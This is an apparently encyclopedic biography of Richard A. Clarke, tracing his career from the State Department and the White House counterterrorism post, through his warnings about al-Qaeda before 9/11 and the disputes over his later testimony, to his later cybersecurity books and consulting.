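# Richard A. Clarke: from White House counterterrorism chief to author on catastrophic risk

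## Who is Richard Clarke, and how did he come to run counterterrorism from the White House?

Richard A. Clarke (born 1950) is a former US official who coordinated counterterrorism policy from the White House in the years before the September 11, 2001 attacks. He later said publicly that the government had failed to prevent them. He has since worked as a consultant and written novels and books on security. People who read about the risks of artificial intelligence tend to come across him through *Warnings* (2017), a book he wrote with R. P. Eddy, a former White House colleague, about experts who foresaw disasters but were ignored. One of the dangers it covers is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

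### From the Pentagon to the State Department

Clarke grew up in Boston, the son of a nurse and a chocolate-factory worker, and graduated from the University of Pennsylvania in 1972. As a student he campaigned against the Vietnam War. Vicky Ward's 2004 magazine profile, *Clarke's Challenge*, quotes him as saying he chose a career in national security "so that Vietnam didn't happen again".

Clarke started in 1973 as a management intern in the Defense Department and, according to Simon & Schuster's *Richard A. Clarke*, worked there as an analyst on nuclear weapons and European security. He earned a master's degree in management from MIT in 1978 and moved to the State Department in 1979, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's short official biography, *Richard A. Clarke*. He became deputy assistant secretary of state for intelligence in 1985, under Ronald Reagan. From August 1989 to July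 1992, he was assistant secretary for politico-military affairs under George H. W. Bush, and at 38 was the youngest person to have held that job.

The post covered arms control and military cooperation. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, Clarke negotiated agreements for American bases in the Middle East, and after the war he led the design of the UN weapons inspections in Iraq. Leslie Gelb, a former boss, told Ward that Clarke could take a complicated technical issue, sort it out and "ram it through the bureaucracy". Others in the department disliked his forcefulness. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker accused Clarke of ignoring Israel's transfers of American weapons to China. Clarke says he investigated the charges and found that only one had substance. He lost the job anyway, and Admiral Jonathan Howe, the deputy national security adviser, helped find him a position at the White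 House.

### The National Security Council and its committees

That place was on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign, military and intelligence policy for the president. Congress created the council in 1947 so that diplomatic and military advice would reach the president together. The 9/11 Commission's *National Policy Coordination* (2004) describes how it works. The president chairs the council. The Principals Committee, one level down, brings together cabinet-level officials without the president, usually under the national security adviser. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, prepares matters for the principals. Many working groups of lower-ranking officials report to the deputies.

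One of these was the Counterterrorism Security Group (CSG), where the FBI and other domestic agencies regularly met with the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department. An NSC staff member who chairs such a group can set the agenda, draft the options and press people who are late, but the departments keep the money, the personnel and the legal authority to act.

Sources disagree about when Clarke became chair of the counterterrorism group. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Richard A. Clarke* says President Bush appointed him chair in 1992 and gave him "a seat" on the NSC. The 9/11 Commission's final report places his chairmanship under Bill Clinton, whose first national security adviser, Anthony Lake, had kept Clarke on to deal with crime, narcotics and terrorism. The later date is more likely, since Ward also describes the State Department as nominally in control of the group when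 Clarke arrived. In 1992 Clarke joined the council's staff, a much lower position than a seat on the council.

### Peacekeeping, Rwanda and the United Nations

Terrorism was at first a small part of Clarke's work. Roger Cressey, later his chief of staff, told Ward that the White House gave Clarke "the areas that no one wanted", including UN peacekeeping. In the autumn of 1993, eighteen American soldiers died in a raid in Mogadishu during the intervention in Somalia, and Clinton ordered a withdrawal under pressure from Congress. Clarke then supervised the writing of Presidential Decision Directive 25, a classified 1994 order that set conditions for American participation in future UN operations.

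During the Rwandan genocide that same year, Clarke advised Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the UN, to ask for the withdrawal of all UN troops from the country. Albright refused, and Lieutenant-General Roméo Dallaire kept a few hundred soldiers there, who saved tens of thousands of people. Clarke later defended the advice to the writer Samantha Power. Intervention "wasn't in America's national interest", he said, and he would advise a president the same way again. His defence is about whose interests an adviser should serve, and doesn't address the lives saved by the small force he wanted to remove.

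Critics also cite the 1996 campaign against Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN secretary-general, who was running unopposed for a second term. Clarke, Albright and two colleagues secretly agreed to unseat him and named the plan Operation Orient Express, hoping that many nations would join in. Every other member of the Security Council voted for Boutros-Ghali, but the United States vetoed him, and Kofi Annan got the post. Clarke tells the story with some pride in his memoir, *Against All Enemies* (2004), including a dash to the Oval Office to stop Clinton from compromising. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, otherwise an admirer of the book, called the affair "a rather shoddy election-year tactic" and noted that Clarke never explains why the removal was so urgent. The only benefit Clarke names is that it helped Albright's chances of becoming secretary of state.

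### The post of national coordinator

Two attacks in early 1993, a shooting outside CIA headquarters and the first bombing of the World Trade Center, made terrorism a higher priority. Clarke and Steven Simon, a colleague on the NSC staff, drafted the directive that Clinton signed in June 1995. It treated terrorism as a national security matter as well as a crime and assigned specific tasks to specific agencies. Clarke also brought customs, transport and emergency-management officials into the CSG.

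On May 22, 1998, Clinton signed two more directives. The first, the White House's *Protection Against Unconventional Threats to the Homeland and Americans Overseas* (1998), set up ten programs and created a National Coordinator for Security, Infrastructure Protection and Counter-Terrorism. The second, the White House's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1998), gave the coordinator the job of coordinating a national effort to protect power, water, banking and telecommunications systems from attack, while a lead agency for each sector worked with the companies that ran them. (Some accounts, Ward's among them, imply that the embassy bombings in East Africa prompted the new post. They happened eleven weeks later.)

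Clarke was the first person to hold the post. He now chaired three interagency groups, on counterterrorism, infrastructure, and preparedness for weapons of mass destruction. He also sat as a full member of the Principals Committee when it met on those subjects, which the 9/11 Commission calls "a highly unusual step for a White House staffer". The press called him the counterterrorism czar.

The coordinator had less authority than the title suggested. A White House press release of the same day, *Combating Terrorism* (1998), announced that the coordinator would "oversee" a broad range of policies and programs. Under the classified directive, which stayed secret until 2014, the coordinator integrated policy "while not directing the activities of agencies" and could only give advice on budgets. Attorney General Janet Reno had pressed for limits of this kind. They reflected the memory of the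 Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which Reagan's NSC staff secretly traded arms to Iran for hostages and diverted the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In *Testimony of Richard A. Clarke* (2004), Clarke said he had no budget, a dozen staff, and no ability to direct the departments.

Clarke's seat with the principals was awkward. One participant told Ward that Clarke usually sat against the wall and only occasionally leaned in to the table. Simon thought the seat was "a Pyrrhic victory" because it had so annoyed Reno and others.

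In practice, Clarke's influence came from the CSG's direct access to the principals. The directive had the CSG report to the deputies, with an exception that let it go straight to the principals. Samuel Berger, Clinton's second national security adviser, made this the usual practice, and often limited the audience further to a "Small Group" of principals who met without aides and kept few records. The 9/11 Commission's staff judged that this worked well for urgent and secret operations. It also meant that the deputies, who ran much of the departments' daily business, knew little about the group's decisions beyond what their bosses or Clarke chose to tell them.

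### How colleagues saw the methods

Clarke had no power to give orders, and most stories about him describe how he got results anyway. Eddy recalled needing CIA maps of the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where a volcano was erupting, on the day of the agency's picnic. Clarke called the operations center and asked whether he had to call the director. The maps arrived in 45 minutes. David Bowker, a former intern, watched Clarke tell a customs official in front of a full meeting that she was not answering his questions and that he was giving her agency's task to someone else. Bowker told Ward that it was embarrassing and that the task was done by the next month.

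Berger said that several colleagues had wanted Clarke fired, and that he kept him because "I wanted a pile driver". In *The Age of Sacred Terror*, Daniel Benjamin and Simon, who both served on Clinton's NSC staff, credit Clarke with a rare gift for spotting new problems early. They also write, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, that he overplayed his hand and needlessly alienated people who might have helped. Steve Coll writes in *Ghost Wars*, his history of the CIA in Afghanistan, that Clarke's enemies thought him "not only mean, but dangerous", a line quoted in Harry Jaffe's *Clarke’s Coziness With the Media Might Help Him Win War With Bush* (2004).

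Much of the praise comes from people who had worked for Clarke, and Cressey was his business partner by 2004, so it should be discounted somewhat. The most important complaint came from some officials who told the 9/11 Commission's staff that Clarke had misled them about what the president had decided. The staff gave no names or examples, so the charge is hard to check, but they printed it alongside their praise for his early and consistent attention to terrorism.

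### The embassy bombings and al-Shifa

On August 7, 1998, Osama bin Laden's network, al-Qaeda, bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania almost simultaneously. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* gives the fullest account of what followed. A CIA plan to have Afghan tribesmen seize bin Laden had been dropped in May. Clarke had thought it "half-assed", and CIA director George Tenet said the decision to cancel it was his. Clarke then pushed the Pentagon to explore military options, so a plan for cruise missile strikes was ready when the embassies were bombed.

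The day after the bombings, Tenet reported that bin Laden and several hundred others would gather at a camp near Khowst in Afghanistan. The principals quickly agreed to strike the camp. They argued for longer about a second target, the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. The CIA had a soil sample from near the plant that tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical used in making the nerve gas VX. Two days before the embassy attacks, Clarke's staff had written that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX" made at a plant in Sudan. Mary McCarthy, the NSC's senior director for intelligence, warned Berger that the link between bin Laden and the plant was "rather uncertain" and that the government needed much better intelligence before considering any action. Senior State Department officials believed they had independently reached the same judgment as Clarke's staff, but the 9/11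 Commission concluded that both were probably relying on a single report.

Clinton ordered both strikes for August 20. The missiles killed 20 to 30 people in the Afghan camps and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. In Khartoum they destroyed the plant, and the Sudanese government invited journalists to see what looked like a harmless factory. In 1999 Clarke publicly linked the plant to "Iraqi nerve gas experts" as well as al-Qaeda. Years later he, Clinton, Berger and Tenet all told the commission that the decision had been right and pointed to the soil sample, which no independent evidence has ever backed up.

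Berger reasoned that he could not face having spared the plant if someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. That may be a good argument for acting on weak evidence when the possible harm is very large, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger, and one sample could not support "almost certainly". Many people suspected Clinton of using the strikes to distract attention from the Monica Lewinsky scandal. The 9/11 Commission thought that this suspicion, the doubts about al-Shifa and the failure to kill bin Laden probably all weighed on later decisions about force. Clarke wrote a strategy paper proposing a sustained campaign, but he could not persuade the principals to continue the strikes.

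### Biological attack and the medical stockpile

The worry about nerve gas was part of a larger worry about unconventional attacks on the United States. In 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people, and neither the FBI nor the CIA had heard of the group. In *The Man Who Protects America From Terrorism*, Tim Weiner (1999) wrote that Clarke routinely dealt with threats such as biological bombs in the Wall Street subway, chemical clouds at the Pentagon and crippling attacks on computers.

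The 1998 directive set a goal of preparing emergency workers in 120 major cities by 2002 for attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also required the health department to work with the Department of Veterans Affairs on stockpiles of antidotes and other medicines. MIT Seminar XXI's *Richard Clarke Session Overview* credits Clarke with the job of building the national stockpile. It is difficult to say how much of the result was his, because the departments did the buying and Clinton had a strong interest of his own in biological weapons. Unlike the al-Shifa strike, medicines and trained hospital staff are useful even if the intelligence about a particular enemy turns out to be wrong.

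### The millennium alert

In late 1999 Jordanian intelligence uncovered an al-Qaeda-linked plot to attack tourists at millennium celebrations. On December 4 Clarke wrote to Berger that if Tenet was right about a planned series of attacks, "we will need to make some decisions NOW". Soon afterwards an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian, trying to bring explosives in from Canada.

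The CSG met constantly, and the principals met almost daily for nearly a month. They pressed Pakistan to hand over suspects, and the government obtained an extraordinary number of warrants for surveillance inside the United States. The FBI rarely told the NSC staff anything about its domestic investigations, but it did during these weeks. Clarke also proposed bombing al-Qaeda's Afghan camps in the last week of the year, but the 9/11 Commission (2004) records that the administration did not do so.

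The attacks did not happen, and Clarke has since treated the episode as proof of what cabinet-level attention can do. The evidence for that is mixed, because the two most important discoveries came from Jordan and from a border post. But the White House clearly did get agencies to share information they normally kept to themselves, which no other method had done.

In January 2000 Clarke reported to Berger the CSG's view that American efforts had "not put too much of a dent" in bin Laden's network abroad, and that sleeper cells might have taken root in the United States. In March the principals endorsed more disruption abroad, tighter immigration controls and better security on the Canadian border. Paying for these measures was harder, because the alert had nearly exhausted the CIA's counterterrorism funds for the year. The White House at first wanted the agency to find the extra $50 million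 to $100 million within its existing budget, but the CIA held out until Congress voted new money. As coordinator, Clarke could only advise on budgets, and CIA officials complained to the 9/11 Commission's staff that he kept promising budget support he could never deliver.

When George W. Bush took office in January 2001, his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, kept Clarke on but took away his seat on the cabinet-level Principals Committee, just as he was asking the committee to meet about al-Qaeda.

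## Did Clarke warn of al-Qaeda before September 11, and was the warning ignored?

Clarke warned the new administration repeatedly and in writing. In its first week he asked for a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda, and the administration took more than seven months to hold it. Clarke has said under oath that a quicker meeting would not have stopped the attacks.

### The memo of January 25, 2001

In October 2000 al-Qaeda suicide bombers blew a hole in the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. Clinton did not retaliate, and the CIA would offer only a "preliminary judgment" that al-Qaeda was responsible. In the administration's last weeks Clarke's staff wrote a new strategy paper. Its goal, according to the 9/11 Commission, was to "roll back" al-Qaeda over three to five years until only a "rump group" remained. Clarke wanted covert aid for Uzbekistan and for the Northern Alliance,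 the Afghan faction still fighting the Taliban government that sheltered bin Laden. He also wanted to resume Predator drone flights over Afghanistan. One sentence in the paper called for military strikes on al-Qaeda and Taliban targets. *'01 Memo to Rice Warned of Qaeda and Offered Plan* (Shane, 2005) reported that the 13-page paper also warned of al-Qaeda cells in the United States and 40 other countries.

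When Rice asked her senior staff to suggest major policy reviews, Clarke answered on January 25, five days after the inauguration. He attached the new paper and the Delenda Plan, his 1998 proposal for a sustained campaign. He wrote that "we urgently need" a review by the principals, and he wanted them to decide whether al-Qaeda was "a first order threat" or whether alarmists were exaggerating it. He listed decisions he thought could not wait, including aid to the Northern Alliance before the spring fighting, new money for the CIA, and a response to the *Cole*. He also cautioned against overestimating the stability of the moderate regional governments that al-Qaeda threatened (Stanford CIS, 2005).

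### Seven months in the Deputies Committee

Rice did not reply to the memo directly. Clarke testified that he was told in response that his committee now reported to the deputies, so he should not be asking for a meeting of the principals. Rice thought good policymaking required his committee to go through the deputies like every other. She wanted an experienced crisis manager, so she let Clarke keep his title and whole staff, which she called rare for a new administration. Clarke saw the change as a demotion and worried that it would slow decisions.

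This was not the only cause of the delay. The disputed election had cut the transition in half, and the Senate had not yet confirmed some of the deputies when they first met informally on March 7. The more important cause was a disagreement about method. Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, wanted to settle policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan first and then fit al-Qaeda into it. Clarke wanted to separate the urgent items and decide them at once. He had a fair point, since the principals met on Iraq and Sudan without waiting for a regional review.

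The full Deputies Committee took up al-Qaeda on April 30. CIA briefers called it the "most dangerous group we face". The deputies endorsed aid to Uzbekistan, put off any major commitment to the Northern Alliance and ordered a review of policy on Pakistan. By Clarke's account in *Against All Enemies*, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, asked why they were starting with one man, bin Laden, and brought up Iraqi terrorism. Clarke replied that he knew of no Iraqi terrorism against the United States since 1993. Wolfowitz objected when Clarke said that bin Laden's threats, like *Mein Kampf*, should be taken literally. Wolfowitz later told the commission that he could not recall saying any of this, so the account of the exchange rests mainly on Clarke's memory.

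Hadley said the White House moved the policy as fast as it could. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, told the commission, "We weren't going fast enough." Armitage's criticism carries some weight because he was still serving in the administration. In May or June Clarke asked for a transfer to a new post on cybersecurity. He said he was frustrated that the administration was not serious about al-Qaeda, though Rice said he never told her so.

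The armed Predator is a partial exception. Clarke pressed hard for it, while the CIA and the Pentagon argued over who would pay for it and who would fire its missiles. But the Air Force was still fixing the missile, originally an anti-tank weapon, and the commission concluded that the arguments made little difference to when the aircraft was ready.

### The summer of 2001

*The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on the summer of 2001, gives the dates of Clarke's messages to Rice, most of which also went to Hadley.

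| Date in 2001 | What Clarke told them |
|---|---|
| March 23 | Terrorists might set off a truck bomb beside the White House, and al-Qaeda probably had cells in the country |
| May 29 | Attacks were likely, and afterwards "we will wonder what more we could have done" |
| June 25 | Six separate intelligence reports had al-Qaeda personnel warning of a coming attack |
| June 28 | The signs of planning "had reached a crescendo", and a major attack was likely in July |
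| July 27 | The surge in reports had stopped, but one suggested that al-Qaeda had only postponed an attack by a few months |

Clarke was right about the enemy and the scale of the attack, and roughly right about the timing, but he did not know the place or the method. Most of the intelligence pointed to attacks overseas. His concern about cells in the United States came from earlier cases, such as the millennium plot, not new reports. The hijackers were foreigners whom al-Qaeda had sent in for the operation, not long-settled sleeper agents.

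The government did act on the warnings of that summer, but mostly abroad. It closed the embassy in Yemen, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and worked with some 20 countries to break up cells. At home it did very little, and Clarke shares the responsibility. On July 5 he met officials from the FBI, the aviation and immigration agencies and others to discuss the threat. They came away believing they could not send warnings to their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could pass on and never received one. Cressey told the commission that Clarke's group did not tell the domestic agencies how to respond, and Rice and Hadley had assumed that dealing with those agencies was Clarke's job. In an email to Rice four days after the attacks, Clarke maintained that the agencies had known a major attack was coming and that it could be in the United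 States.

On August 6 the president's daily intelligence brief included an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Clarke received only a shorter version the next day, which omitted the references to hijackings and to surveillance of buildings in New York. Neither his group nor any other NSC committee met to discuss the article.

### September 4 to September 12

The principals finally met on al-Qaeda on September 4. That day Clarke sent Rice a bitter personal note asking, "are we serious about dealing with the al Qida threat?" He urged the principals to imagine a day when hundreds of Americans lay dead and ask what they would wish they had done earlier. The commissioners granted that his arguments had force, but also read the note as the outburst of an official who, after nine years on the NSC staff, had often failed to persuade the agencies or his superiors.

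The principals approved a draft presidential directive against al-Qaeda with little discussion, but did not decide who would fire the armed Predator. Rice considered the directive a comprehensive new strategy, while Clarke thought it was essentially the paper he had given her in January. The administration's main complaint in 2004, as a reporter put it at a White House (2004) briefing, was that Clarke had only wanted to "roll back" al-Qaeda, whereas Bush wanted to "eliminate" it. The difference was small, since Clarke's paper already had "Eliminating" in its title and Rice had told Bush that the new strategy would take about three years.

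On the morning of September 11 Clarke ran the interagency video conference from the White House, and he opens *Against All Enemies* with the scene. The conference went on for days and coordinated many of the government's decisions. The 9/11 Commission found that it had no immediate effect on the air defence that morning, because none of the Pentagon staff managing the crisis took part in the first hour.

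Clarke writes that on the evening of September 12 Bush told him and some of his staff to find out whether Saddam Hussein was behind the attacks. Bush disputed the details but told the 9/11 Commission that he might well have asked Clarke about Iraq at some point. On September 18 Clarke's office reported to Rice that it had found no "compelling case" that Iraq had planned or carried out the attacks.

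### The book and the apology

*Against All Enemies* came out on March 22, 2004, during Bush's campaign for re-election. Clarke's main charges in the book were that Bush had not treated al-Qaeda as urgent before the attacks and had damaged the fight against terrorism by invading Iraq afterwards. On CBS's *60 Minutes* the evening before publication, Clarke said that Bush had ignored terrorism for months. He was more careful under oath on March 24. According to the transcript of the 9/11 Commission's *Eighth Public Hearing*, he testified that the administration considered terrorism "an important issue but not an urgent issue". The documents support his testimony better than his claim on television.

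He began his testimony by addressing the victims' families: "Those entrusted with protecting you failed you. And I failed you." He asked for their forgiveness. Richard Ben-Veniste, a Democratic commissioner, said that to his knowledge Clarke was the first official to apologize, and the audience applauded.

In *Outrageous Charges by Richard Clarke* (2004), Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the apology an act of "arrogance and manipulation" and accused Clarke of profiting from the attacks. Others suspected that Clarke wanted a job with John Kerry, Bush's Democratic opponent. Clarke answered under oath that he would not accept one, and said he had asked for a Republican ballot in the 2000 primary. Most of the serious objections were about the accuracy of his account, which matters more than his motives.

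### The August 2002 briefing and the missing "plan"

In August 2002, according to CNN's *Interview With Michael Weisskopf* (2002), *Time* magazine reported that Clinton's team had handed Bush's a plan against al-Qaeda, which the new administration then delayed. The White House asked Clarke, still on its staff, to brief reporters anonymously. He told them "there was no plan on Al Qaeda" for Clinton to pass on, according to Fox News' *Transcript Clarke Praises Bush Team in 02*, which the White House cleared for release on the day of his testimony. He also said that Bush's team had decided to pursue the existing policy vigorously and to increase CIA funding for covert action fivefold. Rice told reporters that his two stories "can't be reconciled", according to Farsetta's PR Watch article on the release.

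James Thompson, a Republican commissioner, asked Clarke which version was true. Clarke replied that he had said nothing untrue and had done what presidential aides do, stressing the good points and playing down the bad ones. Bob Kerrey, a Democrat on the commission, thought that publishing a background briefing at all was a breach of trust.

Clarke's explanation is only partly convincing, because although many of the differences are matters of emphasis, some are not. In 2002 he agreed when a reporter summed up his account as "no plan" and "no delay", but in 2004 he testified that the process had slowed things "enormously, by months". He also told the reporters that the extra money had gone into the intelligence budget, but later testified that nobody had found it until after September 11. The commission's findings support his later account on these points, which helps his case against the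 administration but also means that he misled the reporters in 2002.

Rice made a similar claim in *The Washington Post* on March 22, 2004, writing that "No al Qaeda plan was turned over to the new administration." The public could not check this until Elias (2005) published the January memo and the strategy paper in *Bush Administration's First Memo on al-Qaeda Declassified* for the National Security Archive, a private library of declassified documents. The strategy paper has a goal, a time frame and a list of measures, so "no plan" is hard to defend. In 2006 Rice made a better argument, that what her team received was not a *comprehensive* strategy and lacked, for example, a workable approach to Pakistan. Clarke called the paper "a plan with a series of options", which seems about right.

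Rice testified on April 8. Phillips and Dale (2004) wrote in *Setting the Record Straight*, for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that her performance should end any notion that the administration had been complacent. Rice also gave the title of the August 6 brief, and Clarke told reporters that he felt vindicated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clarke Labels It a ‘Nonevent’*.

### Perjury, Iraq, the Saudi flights and Clinton

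Frist's most serious charge was that Clarke had told "two entirely different stories under oath", one to a congressional inquiry in 2002 and another to the commission. Later in the same speech, Frist made the charge conditional, saying it would be serious if Clarke had lied to Congress. He wanted the 2002 testimony declassified so that senators could compare the two. Clarke replied that he had answered every question in 2002, as a member of the administration, and that nobody had asked for his opinion of the administration's urgency.

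The Senate and House intelligence committees had the transcript of Clarke's 2002 testimony released in November 2004, and no perjury case followed. Power Line's *Clarke Testimony Released* (2004), a post on a conservative blog, said the release should end the Democrats' plan to use Clarke. Yet even that post described the testimony as reasonably candid and accused him of making up his story later. The January memo is good evidence against that accusation, because Clarke wrote it nearly eight months before the attacks.

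Critics also pointed to notes from 1999 that seemed to contradict Clarke's dismissal of a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda. That February, he wrote that bin Laden had reportedly met Iraqi officials, who might have offered him asylum. He opposed a spy flight over Afghanistan because he feared that "old wily Usama will likely boogie to Baghdad". The notes show that Clarke took these contacts seriously, but they concern a possible refuge rather than a joint operation, and the commission found no evidence that Iraq helped al-Qaeda attack the United States. Clarke's public claim in 1999 that Iraqi experts were connected to the al-Shifa plant in Sudan is harder to reconcile with his later confidence that there was no link.

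In the days after September 11, the Saudi embassy asked to fly its citizens home, including relatives of bin Laden. Clarke testified that he had referred the request to the FBI, which approved it, but he could not say who had brought it to him. He also said that the ban on flights was still in force and that he didn't think the FBI had interviewed the passengers. Both statements made the flights look worse than they were, and the commission found both mistaken. The charter flights out of the country began on September 14, after the airspace had reopened, and the FBI interviewed 22 of the 26 people on the bin Laden family's flight.

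Clarke told the commission that no issue had ranked higher than al-Qaeda in Clinton's last years. That was generous to Clinton, since the 9/11 Commission (2004) judged that the modest American effort to contain Serbia in the late 1990s was "orders of magnitude larger" than the effort against al-Qaeda. But Clarke also said that Clinton's team had refused to arm the Taliban's Afghan enemies or to keep bombing al-Qaeda's camps. John Lehman, a Republican commissioner troubled by the book, acknowledged that most of the criticism in Clarke's 15 hours of private interviews was of the Clinton years. Clarke said he was harsher on Bush in the book because of the invasion of Iraq, which the commission had not asked him about.

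Frist pointed out that Clarke was the "common denominator" of a decade of failures, and an episode from 1999 lends this some support. That February, the CIA was considering a strike on a desert camp in Afghanistan where bin Laden might have been staying. Clarke told Tenet by phone that the camp looked to him like a luxury hunting trip, and Tenet dropped the idea. In March, Clarke called an official of the United Arab Emirates to complain about Emirati visits to such camps. Within a week the hunters had hurriedly dismantled the camp, and the CIA lost a place to look for bin Laden. Clarke wrote that the CIA had cleared the call, but CIA officials denied it.

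### Would heeding the warning have stopped the attacks?

Slade Gorton, a former Republican senator on the commission, put this to Clarke directly. Suppose the government had adopted everything in the January 25 memo the next day. Was there "the remotest chance" that it would have prevented 9/11? The 9/11 Commission's *Panel I Day Two of the Eighth Public Hearing*, the official transcript, has Clarke's full answer: "No." He added only that the response to al-Qaeda would have begun sooner. (Frist told the Senate two days later that Clarke was claiming the United States could have stopped terrorism if only presidents had listened to him.)

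The answer makes sense because Clarke's proposals were mostly aimed at al-Qaeda's base in Afghanistan and would have taken years, while the pilots for the plot were already in the United States. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, similarly testified that nobody he knew believed killing bin Laden in the weeks before the attacks would have prevented them (PBS, 2004). Kerrey disagreed with Clarke. He thought the Delenda Plan would have amounted to war, and that following Clarke's advice in the 1990s would have substantially reduced the risk.

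There was a better chance of stopping the plot inside the United States. The CIA had known since early 2000 that two al-Qaeda operatives, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, had links to the country, but the FBI began looking for them only in late August 2001. An analyst marked the request "routine", which gave the New York office 30 days, and the office assigned it to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The same month, immigration officers in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student. Nobody told Clarke about any of the three men. The commission believed that a larger search might, with luck, have found al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot. It believed that publicity about Moussaoui could have derailed it too.

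Clarke's defenders can argue that daily meetings of the principals would have brought out this information, as similar meetings had in December 1999. That is possible, but the search for the two men began after the summer's surge in threat reports had passed, and no one working on it had connected it to those reports. Clarke told the commission he would like to think that, if he had known, he would have put the men's names and pictures on every front page. He added that he was speaking with hindsight and that "we'll never know".

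## What did Clarke do about cybersecurity and surveillance, in government and in business?

In October 2001, a month after the attacks, Bush gave Clarke the cybersecurity post he had asked for that spring. Clarke held it until early 2003, then became a private security consultant. In 2013 he helped review American surveillance for President Obama. By then his firm had already helped the United Arab Emirates set up a surveillance unit, a project that has drawn the most serious criticism of his business career.

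### The cyberspace post and the 2003 strategy

As special advisor for cyberspace security, Clarke continued the infrastructure work he had begun under the 1998 directive, now focusing on computer systems. He chaired a board of officials from across the government but had no authority over the companies that owned most of those systems.

Clarke knew how little many organizations understood about their own networks. In 1997 he had helped force the armed services to install devices that detect intruders. He told the magazine Mother Jones in 2019 that an Army general hated the devices because the Army had noticed no attacks before installing them and now noticed attacks all the time.

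The White House published the *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* in February 2003. The strategy called for a national system for responding to attacks, a program to find and fix weaknesses, more training, better security on the government's own networks, and cooperation with other countries. It relied on companies to act voluntarily, on the reasoning that detailed rules would soon be out of date and push everyone towards the same low standard. Critics replied that companies would spend too little on security if left to themselves, because they bear only part of the cost when their poor security harms other people. Some also suspected that industry lobbying had softened the text between drafts.

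In government, Clarke mostly tried to persuade companies to improve their security, and sometimes scolded them. In February 2002 he told a security conference that any company that spent more on coffee than on IT security would be hacked and would deserve it. He resigned at about the time the National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace came out in February 2003, and Bush abolished the cybersecurity board Clarke had chaired at the end of that month. By 2010 Clarke largely agreed with the critics who had wanted regulation, and was arguing for it himself.

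### Good Harbor, Harvard and television

In 2003 Clarke joined Cressey, his former chief of staff, at a new firm, Good Harbor Consulting, which has also operated as Good Harbour International and Good Harbor Security Risk Management. A consultancy like this mainly sells judgment and contacts. It works out what could go wrong at a port or a bank, drafts plans, rehearses them with the managers, and hires subcontractors for the technical work.

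Clarke also taught at Harvard's Kennedy School for five years and commented on security for ABC News. According to his Paladin Capital biography, he spent 15 years at ABC and 14 as Good Harbor's chief executive.

### *Cyber War* and *The Fifth Domain*

Clarke wrote *Cyber War* (2010) with Robert Knake, a specialist in security policy. They define cyber war as a state breaking into another state's computers or networks to cause damage or disruption. They mainly argue that the United States is good at attacking but bad at defending, and depends on networks more than its rivals do. They scored five countries on offence, defence and lack of dependence on networks, then added up the points. North Korea came first with 18, largely because it has so little to attack, and the United States came last with 11. The scores are their own estimates and the three parts count equally, so the ranking illustrates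 their argument but adds little evidence for it.

They proposed that the largest internet carriers screen traffic for malicious code, that regulators require power companies to secure the grid, and that the Pentagon protect its own networks.

The book also imagines an attack that, within 15 minutes, blacks out cities, sets refineries on fire, crashes trains and kills thousands of people. Ryan Singel, reviewing it for *Wired*, called this fiction and complained that the book gave no sources. The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war has to be violent, and that cyberattacks so far had been sabotage, espionage or subversion. Rid's objection is partly about terminology, since Clarke and Knake's definition of cyber war doesn't require violence. Singel's factual objection has held up better. Hackers working for Russia have since cut off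 electricity in parts of Ukraine for hours and caused billions of dollars in damage elsewhere, but no cyberattack has killed people on anything like the scale Clarke and Knake imagined.

Clarke has tended to answer doubts of this kind by refusing to give odds. When Mother Jones asked him how likely a cyberattack was to lead to a conventional war, he said he had always hated giving policymakers probabilities, because the numbers had no statistical basis. He preferred to ask what was preventing an event, and in this case he thought nothing was. That is a reasonable way to find out what is possible, but it is much less useful for deciding which possible disasters to spend money on first.

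*The Fifth Domain* (2019), also with Knake, is more hopeful about defence. Clarke said in the same interview that he and Knake had written "ten years ago" that defence was impossible, but that large companies had since shown they could keep working through an attack and recover quickly. Those companies spent about 8 to 10 percent of their IT budgets on security, while many others spent 3 to 4 percent. Some New York banks ran 50 to 70 different security products. Clarke and Knake saw a lack of political will as the remaining problem. Cities such as Baltimore and Atlanta had not paid for protection and had lost their systems to ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The power grid, the gas pipelines and the military's weapons were still badly protected.

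Clarke also criticized the Trump administration for letting the Pentagon approve cyberattacks that had previously needed the president's consent. He thought that attacks launched without experienced White House supervision would eventually go wrong, and that the United States should expect retaliation because it was so easy to attack.

### The Review Group of 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents taken by Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications abroad. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. On August 27 Obama announced a five-person Review Group to advise on how to protect the country while respecting privacy and keeping the public's trust.

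Clarke's colleagues in the group were Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA; Geoffrey Stone, a civil liberties scholar; Cass Sunstein, a law professor who had run Obama's regulatory office; and Peter Swire, who had been Clinton's chief counselor for privacy. Many people doubted the group's independence. Swire, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the doubts understandable. Four members had worked for Democratic presidents, and Stone had been dean of the law school that hired the young Obama. But he said the group got every briefing it asked for, and its 304-page report was unanimous.

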